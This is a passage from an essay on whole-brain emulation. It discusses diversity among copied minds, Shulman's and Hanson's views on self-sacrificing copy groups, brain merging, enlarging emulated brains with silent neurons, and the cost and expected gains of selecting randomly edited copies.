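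AI agents are useful evidence here because people can already copy them exactly. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026), Yang, Qu and colleagues had groups of agents vote on or debate the answers to problems. Adding identical agents helped at first, then made little difference. Two diverse agents could match or beat 16 identical ones. The study used small language models, and larger ones might behave differently.

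Larger groups can even do worse. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that accuracy on logical reasoning fell by about 27 per cent when the number of agents sharing one model rose from one to eight. The agents' redundant and conflicting arguments confused the reasoning. A group of eight emulated minds could avoid this by letting one copy work alone, but the other seven would then add nothing to the task.

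Giving copies different experiences might restore some diversity. Yang and colleagues also compared groups that drew on the same pool of models but were assigned either the same persona or different ones. Different personas raised the accuracy of voting on school mathematics problems by 0.8 to 4 percentage points, depending on group size. A decade in a different profession would presumably change a person more than a persona changes a language model, but the copies would still have started from the same brain.

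Studies of diversity in human teams are weak evidence of how a team whose members all had the same brain would perform, because even the least diverse human teams consisted of different people. Persuasion's *Diversity Won't Make Your Company More (Or Less) Productive* describes a meta-analysis of 615 reports that found only a very small benefit from diversity. The average correlations between several kinds of diversity and team performance were below 0.1, so diversity accounted for less than 1 per cent of the differences in performance between teams. The relationship was more positive in creative work and research.

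For this reason, Hanson expected copies to be at a disadvantage in creative trades. He thought uniformity might be an advantage in others, such as contract law, where clients would know what to expect from any copy of a well-known lawyer. An employer who wants variety can emulate several people and copy the whole team. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of *The Age of Em*, says that Hanson expects successful teams to multiply this way. Copying the team also preserves its friendships and working habits. Each new team would still share the blind spots of the first, but members of a team could catch one another's mistakes.

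### Shulman's superorganisms

Temporary copies are useful only if they agree to be deleted. Shulman calls a group of related emulations a "superorganism" if its members are willing to sacrifice themselves for their shared aims. Such a group could delete a tired copy and give its hardware to a fresh one. A copy who cared mainly about herself might try to escape.

Shulman thinks some people already have suitable views. Someone who cares about psychological similarity might regard deleting a copy made last night as no worse than forgetting an evening out. He cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned toward the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. But as Shulman acknowledges, the survey question covered only a single successor. It did not cover whether someone should accept her own end because other copies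 would carry on.

Replacing copies could also make them easier to trust. Their values might otherwise drift apart as their experiences differed. A superorganism could test one saved state thoroughly, run only copies of that state, and replace each copy before it had time to change. Two rival countries could use such copies as weapons inspectors, returning them regularly to a saved state so that they could not pass on military secrets. Shulman expects strong competition to favour superorganisms. If wages fell until they barely covered the cost of hardware, a group with slightly more productive workers could outbid everyone else for that hardware.

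Hanson is more sceptical in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias. He thinks contracts and property rights could provide most of the same benefits, because a person could agree to the terms of a copy's life before making the copy. He also points out that minds with the same values can still coordinate badly. He thinks copies of one highly trained worker might cooperate a little more easily than strangers, but that this is no reason to expect a single superorganism to run a whole civilisation.

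His most important objection is that returning copies to a saved state, which prevents their values from drifting, also erases whatever they have learned. If they keep working instead, they specialize in different jobs, and the copy that is best on average may be much worse at each job than the copy that specializes in it. The group could update its saved state from the copy that had learned most, but it would lose what the others had learned. Shulman's method therefore suits an hour of inspection much better than a decade of research.

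### Combining what the copies learn

It would help if one mind could have the memories of all the others. In his 2012 talk, Hanson assumes this is impossible, at least in the early years of emulation. Suppose one copy spends a year learning Polish while another learns the viola. An engineer who wanted to give one person both skills would have two enormous lists of synapse strengths and no obvious way to combine them.

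Programmers can often merge two edited versions of a program because the edits affect different lines. In a brain, one synapse may contribute to many memories. If one copy learned Polish and strengthened a synapse, while another learned the viola and weakened the same synapse equally, averaging the copies would undo both changes. So would adding both changes to the original state. Adding the changes might work if the two skills mostly affected different synapses, but one person's skills are likely to overlap a great deal.

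Sotala and Valpola suggest avoiding the problem by having several streams of thought share one set of synapses from the beginning, so that each stream's learning would build on changes the others had already made. They do not demonstrate that this would work, and it would require a new kind of brain, because the streams would interfere with each other in existing ones.

Animal experiments provide limited evidence that some information can pass directly from one brain to another. *Neurotechnologies for Human Cognitive Augmentation* describes a study in which Deadwyler and colleagues recorded activity in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, while rats performed short-term memory tasks. Transmitting these patterns to untrained rats improved their performance. Transferring a language would be much harder because it would involve long-term changes throughout the brain. For now, teaching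 is the only known way for the copy who learned Polish to share it with the others.

### Wiring brains together

Copies that exchange messages remain separate minds, however fast their connection. Engineers could instead add synapses that let neurons in one emulated brain directly affect neurons in another. Unlike copying, this changes the rule f and requires someone to decide which neurons to connect.

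Sotala and Valpola argue that enough direct links would merge two minds into one. They compare these links to the corpus callosum, a bundle of 200 to 250 million fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. Surgeons have cut this bundle in some patients to stop epileptic seizures from spreading. Each half then seems to have its own knowledge, attention and control of movement, though researchers still dispute how completely the mind divides. Sotala and Valpola reason that if cutting the links produces two minds, adding links might do the reverse. They estimate that this would probably take at least millions of links.

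However, the two halves of a normal brain develop together and learn over many years what each other's signals mean. Two adult brains would have to learn this from scratch. Sotala and Valpola expect a brain to need at least days, and more likely months or years, to learn to work with a new artificial part, and two brains would probably take about as long to learn to work with each other.

Existing connections between brains are far simpler. *BrainNet* (Jiang, Stocco and colleagues, 2019) tested five groups of three people on a game like Tetris. Two players could see the whole screen and decided whether to rotate a falling block. The system read each decision from the electrical activity of the player's brain and sent it to the third player, who could not see where the block had to fit. A magnetic pulse made the third player see a flash of light for "yes" and nothing for "no". The groups got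 81.25 per cent of the trials right, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The third player's decisions shared only about a third of a bit of information with those of the more reliable sender, so the players would have communicated better by speaking.

Implanted electrodes allow closer cooperation. *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* describes an experiment in which two monkeys moved a virtual arm together, one controlling its horizontal position and the other its vertical. Each monkey made fewer errors, and its brain came to respond less to the direction that the other controlled. The monkeys divided the task successfully, but neither gained access to the other's memories.

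Linking emulated brains would not require electrodes. Sotala and Valpola note that connecting a neuron in one emulated brain to a neuron in another might be no different from connecting two neurons in the same brain. Recent copies would also be easier to match than strangers, because each neuron in one copy would have a counterpart in the other that responded to nearly the same things. But recent copies would gain less from a merger, because they would have almost nothing new to offer each other. Sotala and Valpola's example of a useful merger is an economist and a physicist, who might notice a connection between their subjects that neither would have known to ask about.

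A merged pair might also get less done than two separate copies. Different parts of the cortex support competing interpretations of what a person perceives, and signals between them help one interpretation become dominant. This is why a person usually attends to one thing at a time. Sotala and Valpola expect two directly connected brains to settle on a single focus of attention too, so two workers would become one worker with more knowledge. They also say that nobody knows what kind of merging process would preserve the merged mind's sanity.

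## Adding neurons and synapses

Engineers could enlarge a single emulated brain instead of wiring two together. In an online discussion of emulation, one commenter claimed that once people can make a brain by simulating neurons, making it superhuman only requires more hardware. Another replied that the extra processing units would need a function, because if size alone were enough, elephants, which have bigger brains, would be smarter than people.

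Buying processors to run more neurons is easy. The main difficulty, as the reply points out, is that the new neurons also need a place in the emulated brain and connections to other neurons, and they have to learn.

### What software removes and what it leaves open

The skull and the birth canal limit the size of a biological brain but not of an emulated one, and a larger emulated brain need not have longer conduction delays. An emulated brain does need far more energy. A biological brain runs on about 20 watts. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the 20,000 H100s in djbinder's central estimate could draw 14 megawatts, but the emulation's owners can buy more electricity.

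The scan records the position and connections of every neuron the person had, but engineers would have to choose the region, type and connections of any new ones. They could copy the local pattern. If neurons of a certain type usually receive 2,000 synapses, mostly from cells less than a millimetre away, each new neuron of that type could receive the same. This requires no theory of intelligence, but it produces only typical tissue. The person's memories and skills depend on particular connections that formed over a lifetime. The new neurons would make the emulated brain larger, but they would add no memories or skills until learning shaped their connections.

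### Neuron counts across species

Elephants have many more neurons than people. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, broke down the brain tissue of one adult male African elephant into a suspension of cell nuclei and counted the nuclei in small samples. They found 257 billion neurons, three times the human average, but 97.5 per cent of them were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain best known for coordinating movement. The elephant's cerebral cortex weighed more than twice as much as a human one but had a third as many neurons.

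The elephant is therefore a good counterexample to the claim that a brain that is larger or has more neurons must be more intelligent. It doesn't refute the narrower claim that intelligence depends on the number of neurons in the cortex, and Herculano-Houzel and colleagues think their results support it.

Whales looked like a stronger counterexample until recently. *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, a 2014 study, reported that the long-finned pilot whale has twice as many neurons as a human in the neocortex, which makes up most of the cerebral cortex. But in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025) found only 3.2 billion cortical neurons in a species for which an earlier study had estimated 12.8 billion. They think the earlier studies sampled too little tissue, and expect a pilot whale to have about 3 billion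 too. They counted the neurons in half the brain of one minke whale and doubled the result, so someone still needs to recount the pilot whale's neurons.

| Brain | Mass | All neurons | Neurons in the cerebral cortex | Neurons in the cerebellum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | about 1.5 kg | 86 billion | 16 billion | 69 billion |
| African elephant | 4.6 kg | 257 billion | 5.6 billion | 251 billion |
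| Northern minke whale | 2.7 kg | 57 billion | 3.2 billion | 54 billion |

Caspar, Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues once used the whale figures to argue against relying on neuron counts. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* (2025) withdraws that argument because of the new count, but still treats neuron counts as a noisy guide to intelligence. Body size alone accounts for about 80 per cent of the variation among mammal species in the number of neurons in the forebrain, which includes the cortex. Some of a large animal's extra neurons may therefore serve its larger body.

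If more neurons made an animal smarter, we might also expect to see the effect within a species. Caspar and colleagues describe mixed results. Guppies bred for larger brains did better on some tests, but a study of laboratory mice found no such link. In people there seems to be a moderate effect, which differs between men and women.

These comparisons suggest adding neurons to an emulated brain's cortex before its cerebellum. They are poor evidence of how much the person would gain, because human and elephant brains differ in much more than their number of cortical neurons, and every animal in these studies grew up with its neurons rather than having them added later.

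### Brain size and intelligence in people

Comparisons between people avoid some of these problems. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) combined 194 independent samples with more than 26,000 people. The studies measured brain volume with MRI or CT scans and intelligence with standard tests. Among healthy people the correlation was 0.24, so brain volume accounted for about 6 per cent of the differences in test scores.

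Researchers had disagreed about the size of this correlation for decades. A 1991 study of 20 men found a correlation of 0.51. Pietschnig and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis in hundreds of reasonable ways, changing which studies they included and how they combined them. The correlation was always positive but ranged from 0.10 to 0.37. Correlations had fallen over the years, and published ones tended to be larger than unpublished ones, so the team considers its own estimate an upper limit. *Brain maps of general cognitive function and spatial correlations*, a 2024 analysis of several large groups, found a slightly weaker correlation of about 0.18 for cortical volume.

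We can use the correlation to estimate roughly what enlargement would do. IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, so we would expect a person whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average to score 0.24 × 15, or 3.6 points, above average. The standard deviation of brain volume is roughly a tenth of the average. If adding tissue to an adult brain had the same effect as being born with the genes for a larger one, 10 per cent more brain would add three or four IQ points. This would make little difference to an average person, but it might be enough to reach Chalmers's AI+ if the engineers began with one of the most intelligent people alive.

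The calculation assumes that larger brains cause higher scores, and some evidence supports this. Lee and Morris (2025), in *Three Promising Directions in the Study of Intelligence With Genetic Methods*, review a study that compared siblings, who share parents and usually a home, and found that the sibling with the larger brain tended to have the higher IQ. They also describe a genetic test of whether brain size affects intelligence. If it does, genetic variants that enlarge the brain should also raise IQ, but many variants that raise IQ could do so without changing brain size. All 24 variants most clearly linked to brain volume affected IQ in the same direction as volume. Of the 243 variants most clearly linked to IQ, only 62 per cent affected brain volume in the same direction as IQ, not far above the 50 per cent expected by chance.

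This pattern weakened when larger studies added more variants. Lee and Morris suggest that brain volume may be a proxy for something else, such as the number of neurons in certain critical regions. But Pietschnig and colleagues argue that the correlation is too weak for the sheer number of neurons to explain why some people are more intelligent than others.

Brain volume is a poor measure of neuron number. *When larger brains do not have more neurons* found little relationship between the two across individual mice. *The uniqueness of the human brain* cites three studies in which the number of cortical neurons varied by 100 per cent or more between people, including one that found between 10 and 25 billion. Adding 10 per cent more neurons to an average cortex would therefore leave it well within the normal human range, so the change looks fairly safe but is also less likely to have a superhuman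 result.

A large brain can also be a sign of a disorder. People with megalencephaly, a condition that enlarges the brain, typically score below average on IQ tests, according to Medical Xpress' *Larger brains do not lead to high IQs* (2015). Any advantage of a larger brain seems to depend on how the extra tissue grew.

How the tissue is connected probably matters too, but engineers have no simple measure to aim for. *Investigating robust associations between functional connectivity based on graph theory* found no consistent link between general intelligence and the overall efficiency of people's brain networks. Petrova (2026), in *Global brain efficiency fails to predict general intelligence in large study*, reports a similar result from another study, in which the connection patterns of particular regions predicted intelligence better. To use that finding, an engineer would need to know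 which regions to change and how.

### Cells, genes and senses added to animals

Animal experiments are closer to what an engineer would do, because researchers add something and observe the result. In 2013 Xiaoning Han and colleagues at the University of Rochester transplanted human glial progenitor cells into the brains of newborn mice. These cells mature into glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. Most of the transplanted cells became astrocytes, which support neurons and influence their synapses. Human astrocytes are larger and more complex than mouse astrocytes, and *Future think*, which discusses the experiment as a form of brain augmentation, notes that they work about three times as fast.

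The human cells spread through the cortex and the hippocampus, kept their human features, and joined the mouse's own network of astrocytes. *Modeling and Targeting Neuroglial Interactions with Human Pluripotent Stem Cell Models* reports that the mice had stronger synaptic transmission and learned better than ordinary mice. Their synapses also showed more long-term potentiation, a lasting increase in strength that is important for memory. Mice that Han's team gave mouse glial cells did not improve, so the benefit apparently came from using human cells rather than from the transplant itself.

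These results show that added cells can improve a brain without anyone planning their connections. But the mice were newborn, and their brains developed around the human cells. Adult brains may also accept new glia. In *Engrafted glial progenitor cells yield long-term integration and sensory improvement*, Yang, Gong and colleagues (2022) report that transplanted cells settled in the brains of aged mice and improved their responses to sensory signals. Restoring some of what an old animal has lost, though, is easier to imagine than improving a healthy adult.

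Even the glia results can be hard to interpret. In *Human PSEN1 Mutant Glia Improve Spatial Learning and Memory in Aged Mice*, researchers transplanted human glia carrying a mutation that causes an inherited form of Alzheimer's disease. The cells survived for at least 18 months. The mutation was associated with better spatial learning, especially in males, though the researchers urge caution.

The glia experiments also have no direct equivalent in many emulations. If the functional model includes only neurons and synapses, there are no astrocytes to replace. An engineer could try to imitate the astrocytes' effects by changing the rules for synapses, but would first have to find out which of those effects helped the mice.

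Genes can enlarge the cortex. ARHGAP11B, a gene found only in humans, makes certain cells in the developing brain divide more often before they become neurons. Heide and colleagues (2020) put it into marmosets, small monkeys whose brains are normally almost smooth. The fetuses developed a larger cortex with more neurons in its upper layers, and folds began to form. The researchers ended the pregnancies before birth, so they could not test whether the animals would have been smarter. Xing and colleagues (2021) raised mice with the gene to adulthood. The adults still had a larger cortex, were less anxious, and adapted better when what they had learned no longer applied.

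The mouse study is encouraging because the extra neurons came with a measurable improvement. But those neurons were present from the start, when axons (the long fibres that carry a neuron's signals) were still growing towards their targets. So the experiment is more like training a new mind with a larger cortex, as Byrnes imagines, than upgrading someone who has lived for forty years.

Mice produce new neurons in the hippocampus throughout life, and these cells join existing circuits. *Age-related decline in cognitive flexibility* studied mice that had to find a platform hidden in a pool of water and then learn a new location when the researchers moved it. Mice with more adult-born neurons found the new location faster on the first day (the correlation between neuron number and time taken was −0.66). Among 14-month-old mice, this link disappeared by the end of training. The extra neurons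 may have helped the animals adapt sooner without raising the level they eventually reached. Alternatively, healthier mice may have both produced more neurons and learned faster. Still, a working brain can take in new neurons without losing its old memories, at least in a region that evolved to do so.

An adult brain can sometimes use a new kind of input as well. *Gene therapy for red–green colour blindness in adult primates* (Mancuso et al., 2009) describes two male squirrel monkeys that had been colour-blind from birth because their eyes lacked a pigment. A virus carried the human gene for the pigment into some of their light-sensitive cells. About 20 weeks later, once the cells were producing enough pigment, the monkeys could distinguish colours they had previously confused, without extra neurons or brain surgery.

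Adding a sense to an emulated mind might therefore be easier than adding cortex. But some female squirrel monkeys naturally see the full range of colours, so the males may have inherited circuits that could already use the new signal. An emulated mind given a magnetic sense might lack such circuits. Seeing more colours also doesn't improve anyone's reasoning about them.

### A cautious procedure

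Engineers could try to enlarge an emulated brain without disturbing the old wiring. They would first save the mind's complete state and choose a small patch of cortex. They would then add neurons there with ordinary incoming synapses, but set the strength of all their outgoing synapses to zero. The new neurons would receive signals and fire, but nothing else in the brain would respond to them.

The next step would be to check that the mind's behaviour hasn't changed. This test could be unusually strict, because if the enlarged brain and the original start from the same state and receive the same inputs, every old neuron should fire at exactly the same moments in both. Engineers would have to give the new neurons their own supply of random numbers, so that the old ones still received theirs in the original order. They would also have to add up each neuron's inputs in the same order as before.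 Computers round numbers, so a different order can change the last digit of a sum, which could be enough to make the two brains diverge. A mismatch could also mean that the new neurons were affecting the old ones in another way, such as by absorbing a chemical that both needed.

The engineers could then let the incoming synapses change through plasticity while keeping the outgoing synapses at zero strength. A new neuron might learn to respond to a certain kind of shape or a particular word. The person would notice nothing, and the engineers could inspect what each neuron had learned before connecting its outputs.

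The engineers would then allow the outgoing synapses to grow. Under some plasticity rules, a synapse changes by a percentage of its current strength, so one that starts at zero will stay there. They would have to give these synapses a very small strength, and the enlarged mind would diverge from the original from that moment.

The engineers would also have to watch for runaway activity. Suppose each spike in a patch of cortex triggers an average of 0.9 further spikes. One spike from outside then leads to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 spikes in total. If the new neurons raise the average by 10 per cent, to 0.99, the total becomes 100. Real cortex has inhibitory neurons that hold activity down, so the engineers would need to add enough of those too, and strengthen the new neurons' outputs slowly.

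Finally, the engineers would check that the person's old memories and skills were intact and that there were no seizures or changes in personality. People also improve with practice, so to find out whether the new neurons had helped, the engineers would compare the enlarged mind with an unaltered copy that had lived through the same months.

Nearly every step is reversible, and the early ones need little understanding of how the brain thinks. But the procedure relies on plasticity to make the new neurons useful, and that may not happen. Many learning rules strengthen synapses between neurons that already fire together, so a new neuron might learn to repeat what its neighbours do. This could make the brain more resistant to damage without making it more intelligent.

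### How engineers enlarge artificial networks

Engineers can already enlarge an artificial neural network without changing its output. An artificial neuron with activity h contributes w × h to another neuron through a connection of weight w. *Net2Net* (Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens, 2015) widens a network by duplicating neurons. The two resulting neurons each have the original's incoming connections and half its outgoing weight, so together they contribute (w/2)h + (w/2)h = wh, as the original did. *Net2Net* also deepens networks by inserting layers that at first pass their input on unchanged. In the paper's experiments, the enlarged networks learned faster than networks of the same size trained from scratch.

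Another method adds neurons like the silent ones described above. A new neuron with activity h′ has an outgoing weight of zero, so at first it contributes 0 × h′, or nothing. Training can still change that weight. Artificial networks usually learn by gradient descent, which adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the network's error. The adjustment to an outgoing weight is proportional to h′, so the weight begins to change as long as the new neuron is active. If the incoming and outgoing weights are both zero, neither can start to change in a simple network. *GradMax* (Evci et al., 2022) chooses the starting weights of new neurons so that training changes them as quickly as possible.

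When a neuron is duplicated, training adjusts the two identical copies in the same way, so they continue to act as one neuron. Chen and colleagues add a little random noise so that the copies can specialise.

Duplication would be less exact in an emulated brain. Synapses are unreliable, and a functional model may represent this by making each one fail at random. Suppose a synapse of strength w works half the time. Its average effect is w/2, with a variance of w²/4. Two independent synapses of strength w/2 have the same average effect, but their combined variance is only w²/8. The duplicated connection is less noisy, so the mind has changed slightly. Duplication could also change learning. If a plasticity rule adds a fixed amount to a synapse after each experience, two half-strength synapses will together gain twice as much as the original would have. Silent neurons avoid both problems until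 their outputs are switched on.

The comparison with artificial networks fails mainly at the learning stage. Gradient descent calculates how every weight affects the error, so even a new neuron deep inside the network receives a useful correction. Nobody has shown that the brain has an equally precise method, and an emulation copies whatever method the brain uses. Engineers can also train an enlarged network on enormous amounts of text or images, while an emulated person has to live through each experience. Some brain circuits change much less after childhood, which is one reason adults rarely learn a new language without an accent. Engineers might be able to restore those circuits' youthful plasticity, but the skills already stored there would then be easier to overwrite.

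### What a 10 per cent larger brain would cost

Adding 10 per cent to a brain of 86 billion neurons means 8.6 billion more neurons and, at the usual average of about 2,000 synapses per neuron, 17 trillion more synapses. At 16 bytes each, the new synapses would take up about 0.27 petabytes, enough to fill the memory of 3,400 H100s.

This assumes that the number of synapses grows in proportion to the number of neurons. If each neuron instead stays connected to the same fraction of the others, the number of synapses grows as the square of the number of neurons. Adding 10 per cent more neurons then adds 21 per cent more synapses (1.1² = 1.21), or 36 trillion, which would need about 7,100 H100s.

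The larger figure is the better estimate for the cautious procedure, because that procedure keeps all the old synapses and each new neuron needs both incoming and outgoing ones. If the new neurons have as many of each as the old ones do, connections from old neurons to new ones add 10 per cent more synapses, connections from new neurons to old ones add another 10 per cent, and connections among the new neurons add the remaining 1 per cent. With only 17 trillion extra synapses, the new neurons would have roughly half the usual number of connections in each direction.

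New neurons are also useless if they cannot learn. Storing the extra variables for plasticity, at the rate djbinder assumes, raises the requirement from 7,100 H100s to about 9,200. At djbinder's price of $2 an hour per processor, the new tissue would cost about $18,000 an hour to run. If the neurons took two subjective years to become useful, an emulation running at 5 times real time would need nearly five months, and the new tissue would cost around $65 million to run before anyone knew whether it worked. The rest of the brain and the unaltered copy would have to run for the same period.

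The hardware would scale smoothly. Each extra processor would hold roughly a million new neurons, or 0.001 per cent of the brain, and engineers could add as many processors as they wanted. Nobody knows whether intelligence would increase as smoothly. The first million neurons might help a little and the next million a little less, or the person might not improve at all until a whole new region had learned to work with the old ones. Engineers could begin without any new understanding of the brain by copying the local wiring. But if the new neurons only repeated what their neighbours did, engineers would need to work out what else to connect them to, which the original scan would not show.

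## Changing copies by trial and selection

Engineers could try to improve an emulated brain without knowing which changes would help. They could make 1,000 copies of an emulated mathematician, alter each one slightly and at random, give them all the same problems, and keep the copy that does best. Then they could copy that one, alter the new copies, and repeat the process. Programmers call this an evolutionary algorithm. Like natural selection, it needs variation and a way of choosing, but it doesn't require anyone to understand why some copies do better.

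Alex Mennen, who has written about how emulation might affect AI risk, argues that this procedure could start an intelligence explosion. Emulated minds would run the algorithm on themselves, selecting for general intelligence. Eventually they would be clever enough to work out how to improve themselves deliberately, and would no longer need blind selection. If Mennen is right, Chalmers's objection is much weaker, because anyone who can copy a mind already has most of what the procedure needs.

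### Whether brains tolerate random changes

Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, expects much less. He argues that nobody understands complex brains well enough to usefully reorganise an emulated one beyond "a limited set of tweaks". Random changes to something so intricate would mostly damage it.

Hanson does expect some tweaks to work, and his wage forecast assumes a time when about 1,000 useful ones are available. But he expects almost all emulated minds to fall near the range of human variation, and *Variations*, a later chapter of the book, suggests that further tweaks may not add much value after a first burst of exploration. He also thinks the brain's design is far from the physical limits on what a mind could do with the same energy and materials. He and Mennen can therefore agree that better designs exist, though they disagree about how far small changes can go towards one.

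Software rot is one reason the gains might run out. Programs get harder to change as patches accumulate, and Hanson points out that attempts to tidy them have only limited success. If emulated minds are similar, each edit the engineers keep will make the next useful one harder to find.

The usual reply is that brains are tougher than Hanson thinks. People keep functioning after strokes, with deformed brains, and even after surgeons remove a hemisphere. James Miller adds in *Singularity Rising* (2012) that if you hit someone, infected his brain with parasites and fed him strange information, he would probably still think much as he did before.

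But a brain's ability to survive damage doesn't show that it would be easy to improve through random edits. That ability could even make improvement harder, because a brain that compensates for a harmful edit may also compensate for a helpful one. Random edits would then be fairly safe but of little use.

Brains are also most robust to the kinds of disruption they evolved with. Miller concedes that moving a mind into a computer might introduce changes that brains never evolved to withstand. djbinder's memo separates the moment-to-moment signalling between neurons from the rules for learning. The signalling seems robust, since patients who lose a lot of brain tissue can still think and speak. The learning rules look more delicate, since drugs and lost sleep disturb them so easily. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might resemble someone who had taken a drug for years, recognisably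 the same person but with altered emotions and habits. If so, an engineer can probably change a few thousand synapses with little effect, while changing a learning rule could greatly improve or harm the mind.

### Why evolution has not made the improvement already

Natural selection has been altering brains and keeping the best for hundreds of millions of years, so it should already have found the easy improvements. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave this argument its usual name, after the mouse in *Flowers for Algernon* whose artificially raised intelligence doesn't last. His *Algernon's Law* (1996) states it as "Any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage". Gwern's *The Algernon Argument* (2010) also takes up the idea, which writers often use against drugs that are supposed to make people smarter. Scientific American's *Ritalin and Other Cognitive-Enhancing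 Drugs Probably Won't Make You Smarter* describes a version by the researchers Hills and Hertwig, who object to treating such drugs like education because natural selection has acted on memory and attention but never on calculus courses.

In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) turn the argument into a question about any proposed enhancement: if it would be an improvement, why haven't we already evolved it? They call this the evolutionary optimality challenge. If there is no good answer, the proposal probably has a hidden drawback. There are several kinds of good answer, and some are more available to an emulated mind than to a biological one.

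The improvement may have required too much food. The brain makes up 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its energy, or about 60 per cent in newborns. Even a short burst of mental effort lowers blood glucose by about 5 per cent, and raising glucose improves performance on demanding tasks. A gene that made neurons more active might therefore have caused its carrier to starve when food was scarce. In an emulation, more activity only means more spikes to process, and most of the hardware is used to store synapses anyway.

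Modern life also requires different mental abilities from those the brain evolved for. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, point out that evolution has done little to select specifically for reading or arithmetic, and suggest that fairly small neurological changes might greatly improve both, perhaps with some loss of smell, navigation or movement planning. Hunter-gatherers also had to keep watching for predators, a habit that would distract someone reading a spreadsheet for hours. An emulated mathematician working in a virtual office could give up her sense of smell more easily than most people could.

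Evolution's aims also differed from ours. Bostrom and Sandberg compare the enhancer to a mediocre technician who could never design a car but could turn a new BMW into a crude device for collecting rain. A woman who cared more about proofs than about finding a partner would tend to leave fewer descendants, but her employer might prefer her for it. This difference in aims answers the challenge well, though the edit works by changing what she wants.

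Finally, evolution lacked some of the tools, since it could change only genes, which are far too few to specify the brain's synapses one by one. Its failure to find an improvement is therefore good evidence about edits that genes could have made, such as adding receptors of a certain type, but weak evidence about edits to particular synapses in a particular adult. Bostrom and Sandberg advise caution with this kind of answer, because evolution has often done with primitive means what engineers still can't do. Caution is also warranted here because the person's own learning already adjusts those synapses every day, guided by experience, while random edits have no such guidance.

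JanBrauner (2019), in *The evolutionary argument against cognitive enhancement research is weak*, offers iodine supplements and coffee as counterexamples. Iodine worked very well, but by correcting a deficiency, which the argument never ruled out. Coffee is a better example, though Bostrom and Sandberg are wary of stimulants. Nobody fully understands the functions of sleep, so a drug that lets people sleep less may have a downside that we can't yet identify.

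Some people are much more intelligent than others, so evolution can't have spread every improvement to everyone. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, TsviBT (2024) notes that natural selection can only remove harmful mutations up to a point, and that people could select more strongly than nature did. But natural differences in intelligence come mostly from many small effects, and no common gene variant accounts for even 1 per cent of the variation in IQ. This suggests that engineers who make random edits should expect gains of about one IQ point at a time.

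### What one generation of selection gains

Suppose that the random edits have effects that differ from copy to copy, with a standard deviation of σ, and that the average edit makes the mathematician worse by an amount h. If the effects follow a bell curve, the best of 1,000 copies will on average be 3.24 standard deviations above the average copy. The engineers can't observe ability directly, however, and have to rely on test scores. Let ρ be the reliability of the test, meaning here the correlation between the copies' scores and their true abilities. If the engineers keep the copy with the highest score, her expected gain over the original is:

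gain = 3.24ρσ − h

TsviBT uses the same kind of calculation for selecting genomes. Existing genetic scores explain more than 12 per cent of the variation in IQ, which corresponds to a correlation of just over a third. Raising the score by 10 standard deviations should therefore raise IQ by more than 3.3 standard deviations, or about 50 points. Geneticists can make this estimate because billions of people already have different genomes. There is no such population for random edits to an emulated brain, so engineers would have to test every edit themselves.

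Suppose σ is 1 IQ point, h is half a point, and luck on the day moves each score by about 3 points. The reliability is then 1/√(1² + 3²), or 0.32, and the expected gain is 1.0 − 0.5, or about half a point. The winner's score, however, will be about 10 points above the average copy's, and nine of those points will be luck.

Better testing helps more than extra copies. If the engineers average nine independent tests of each copy, luck moves the result by only 1 point, the reliability rises to 0.71, and the gain becomes 1.8 points. Testing 10,000 copies once each takes about as many tests, but it adds only 0.2 points to the gain, because the best copy's expected score rises only from 3.24 to 3.85 standard deviations above the average.

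The size of the edits matters as well. While edits are small, doubling their size should roughly double the spread of their effects and quadruple the average harm. With the same noisy test as before, the results look like this:

| Size of edit | Spread of effects (σ) | Average harm (h) | Reliability (ρ) | Expected gain in IQ points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.55 | 1.6 |
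| 4 | 4 | 8 | 0.80 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 6 | 18 | 0.89 | −0.6 |

If edits are too small, the test can't distinguish their effects from noise, and if they are too large, they do more harm than selection can make up for. In the last row, the engineers would do better to keep the original. Nobody knows the real values for a brain, so we can't use the table to decide whether Mennen or Hanson is right, but it does show what they would have to measure. Chalmers considers it unlikely that human intelligence is at a local maximum, but if it were, even the best small edit would do harm.

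Keeping only one winner also wastes information. The ten highest-scoring copies of the smallest kind would each be about a third of a point better than the original. If the engineers applied all ten edits to one brain and the effects added up, she would gain about 3.4 points instead of half a point. The effects might not add up, though. Two edits that each make a patch of cortex slightly more excitable might cause a seizure when combined, even if each is harmless alone.

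The test gets harder to write as the copies improve. Psychologists calibrate IQ tests on ordinary people, so the scores mean little above the human range. The engineers could use problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as proofs that a computer can verify, but they would then be selecting for skill at proofs.

### What twenty generations would cost

Some edits would show their effects within an hour, but a change to a plasticity rule might take months, because the engineers would have to see what the copy learned and whether she retained it. If each generation needs six subjective months of testing and the copies run at 5 times real time, a generation takes about five calendar weeks. Twenty generations would take two years, compared with about five centuries for ordinary human evolution.

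Trial and selection would be expensive. At djbinder's price of about $40,000 an hour for one mind, a six-month test would cost $35 million. Testing 1,000 variants would cost $35 billion per generation, or $700 billion for twenty generations. Running all the copies at once would take about half of the H100s or equivalents that djbinder's memo forecasts will exist worldwide at the end of 2026.

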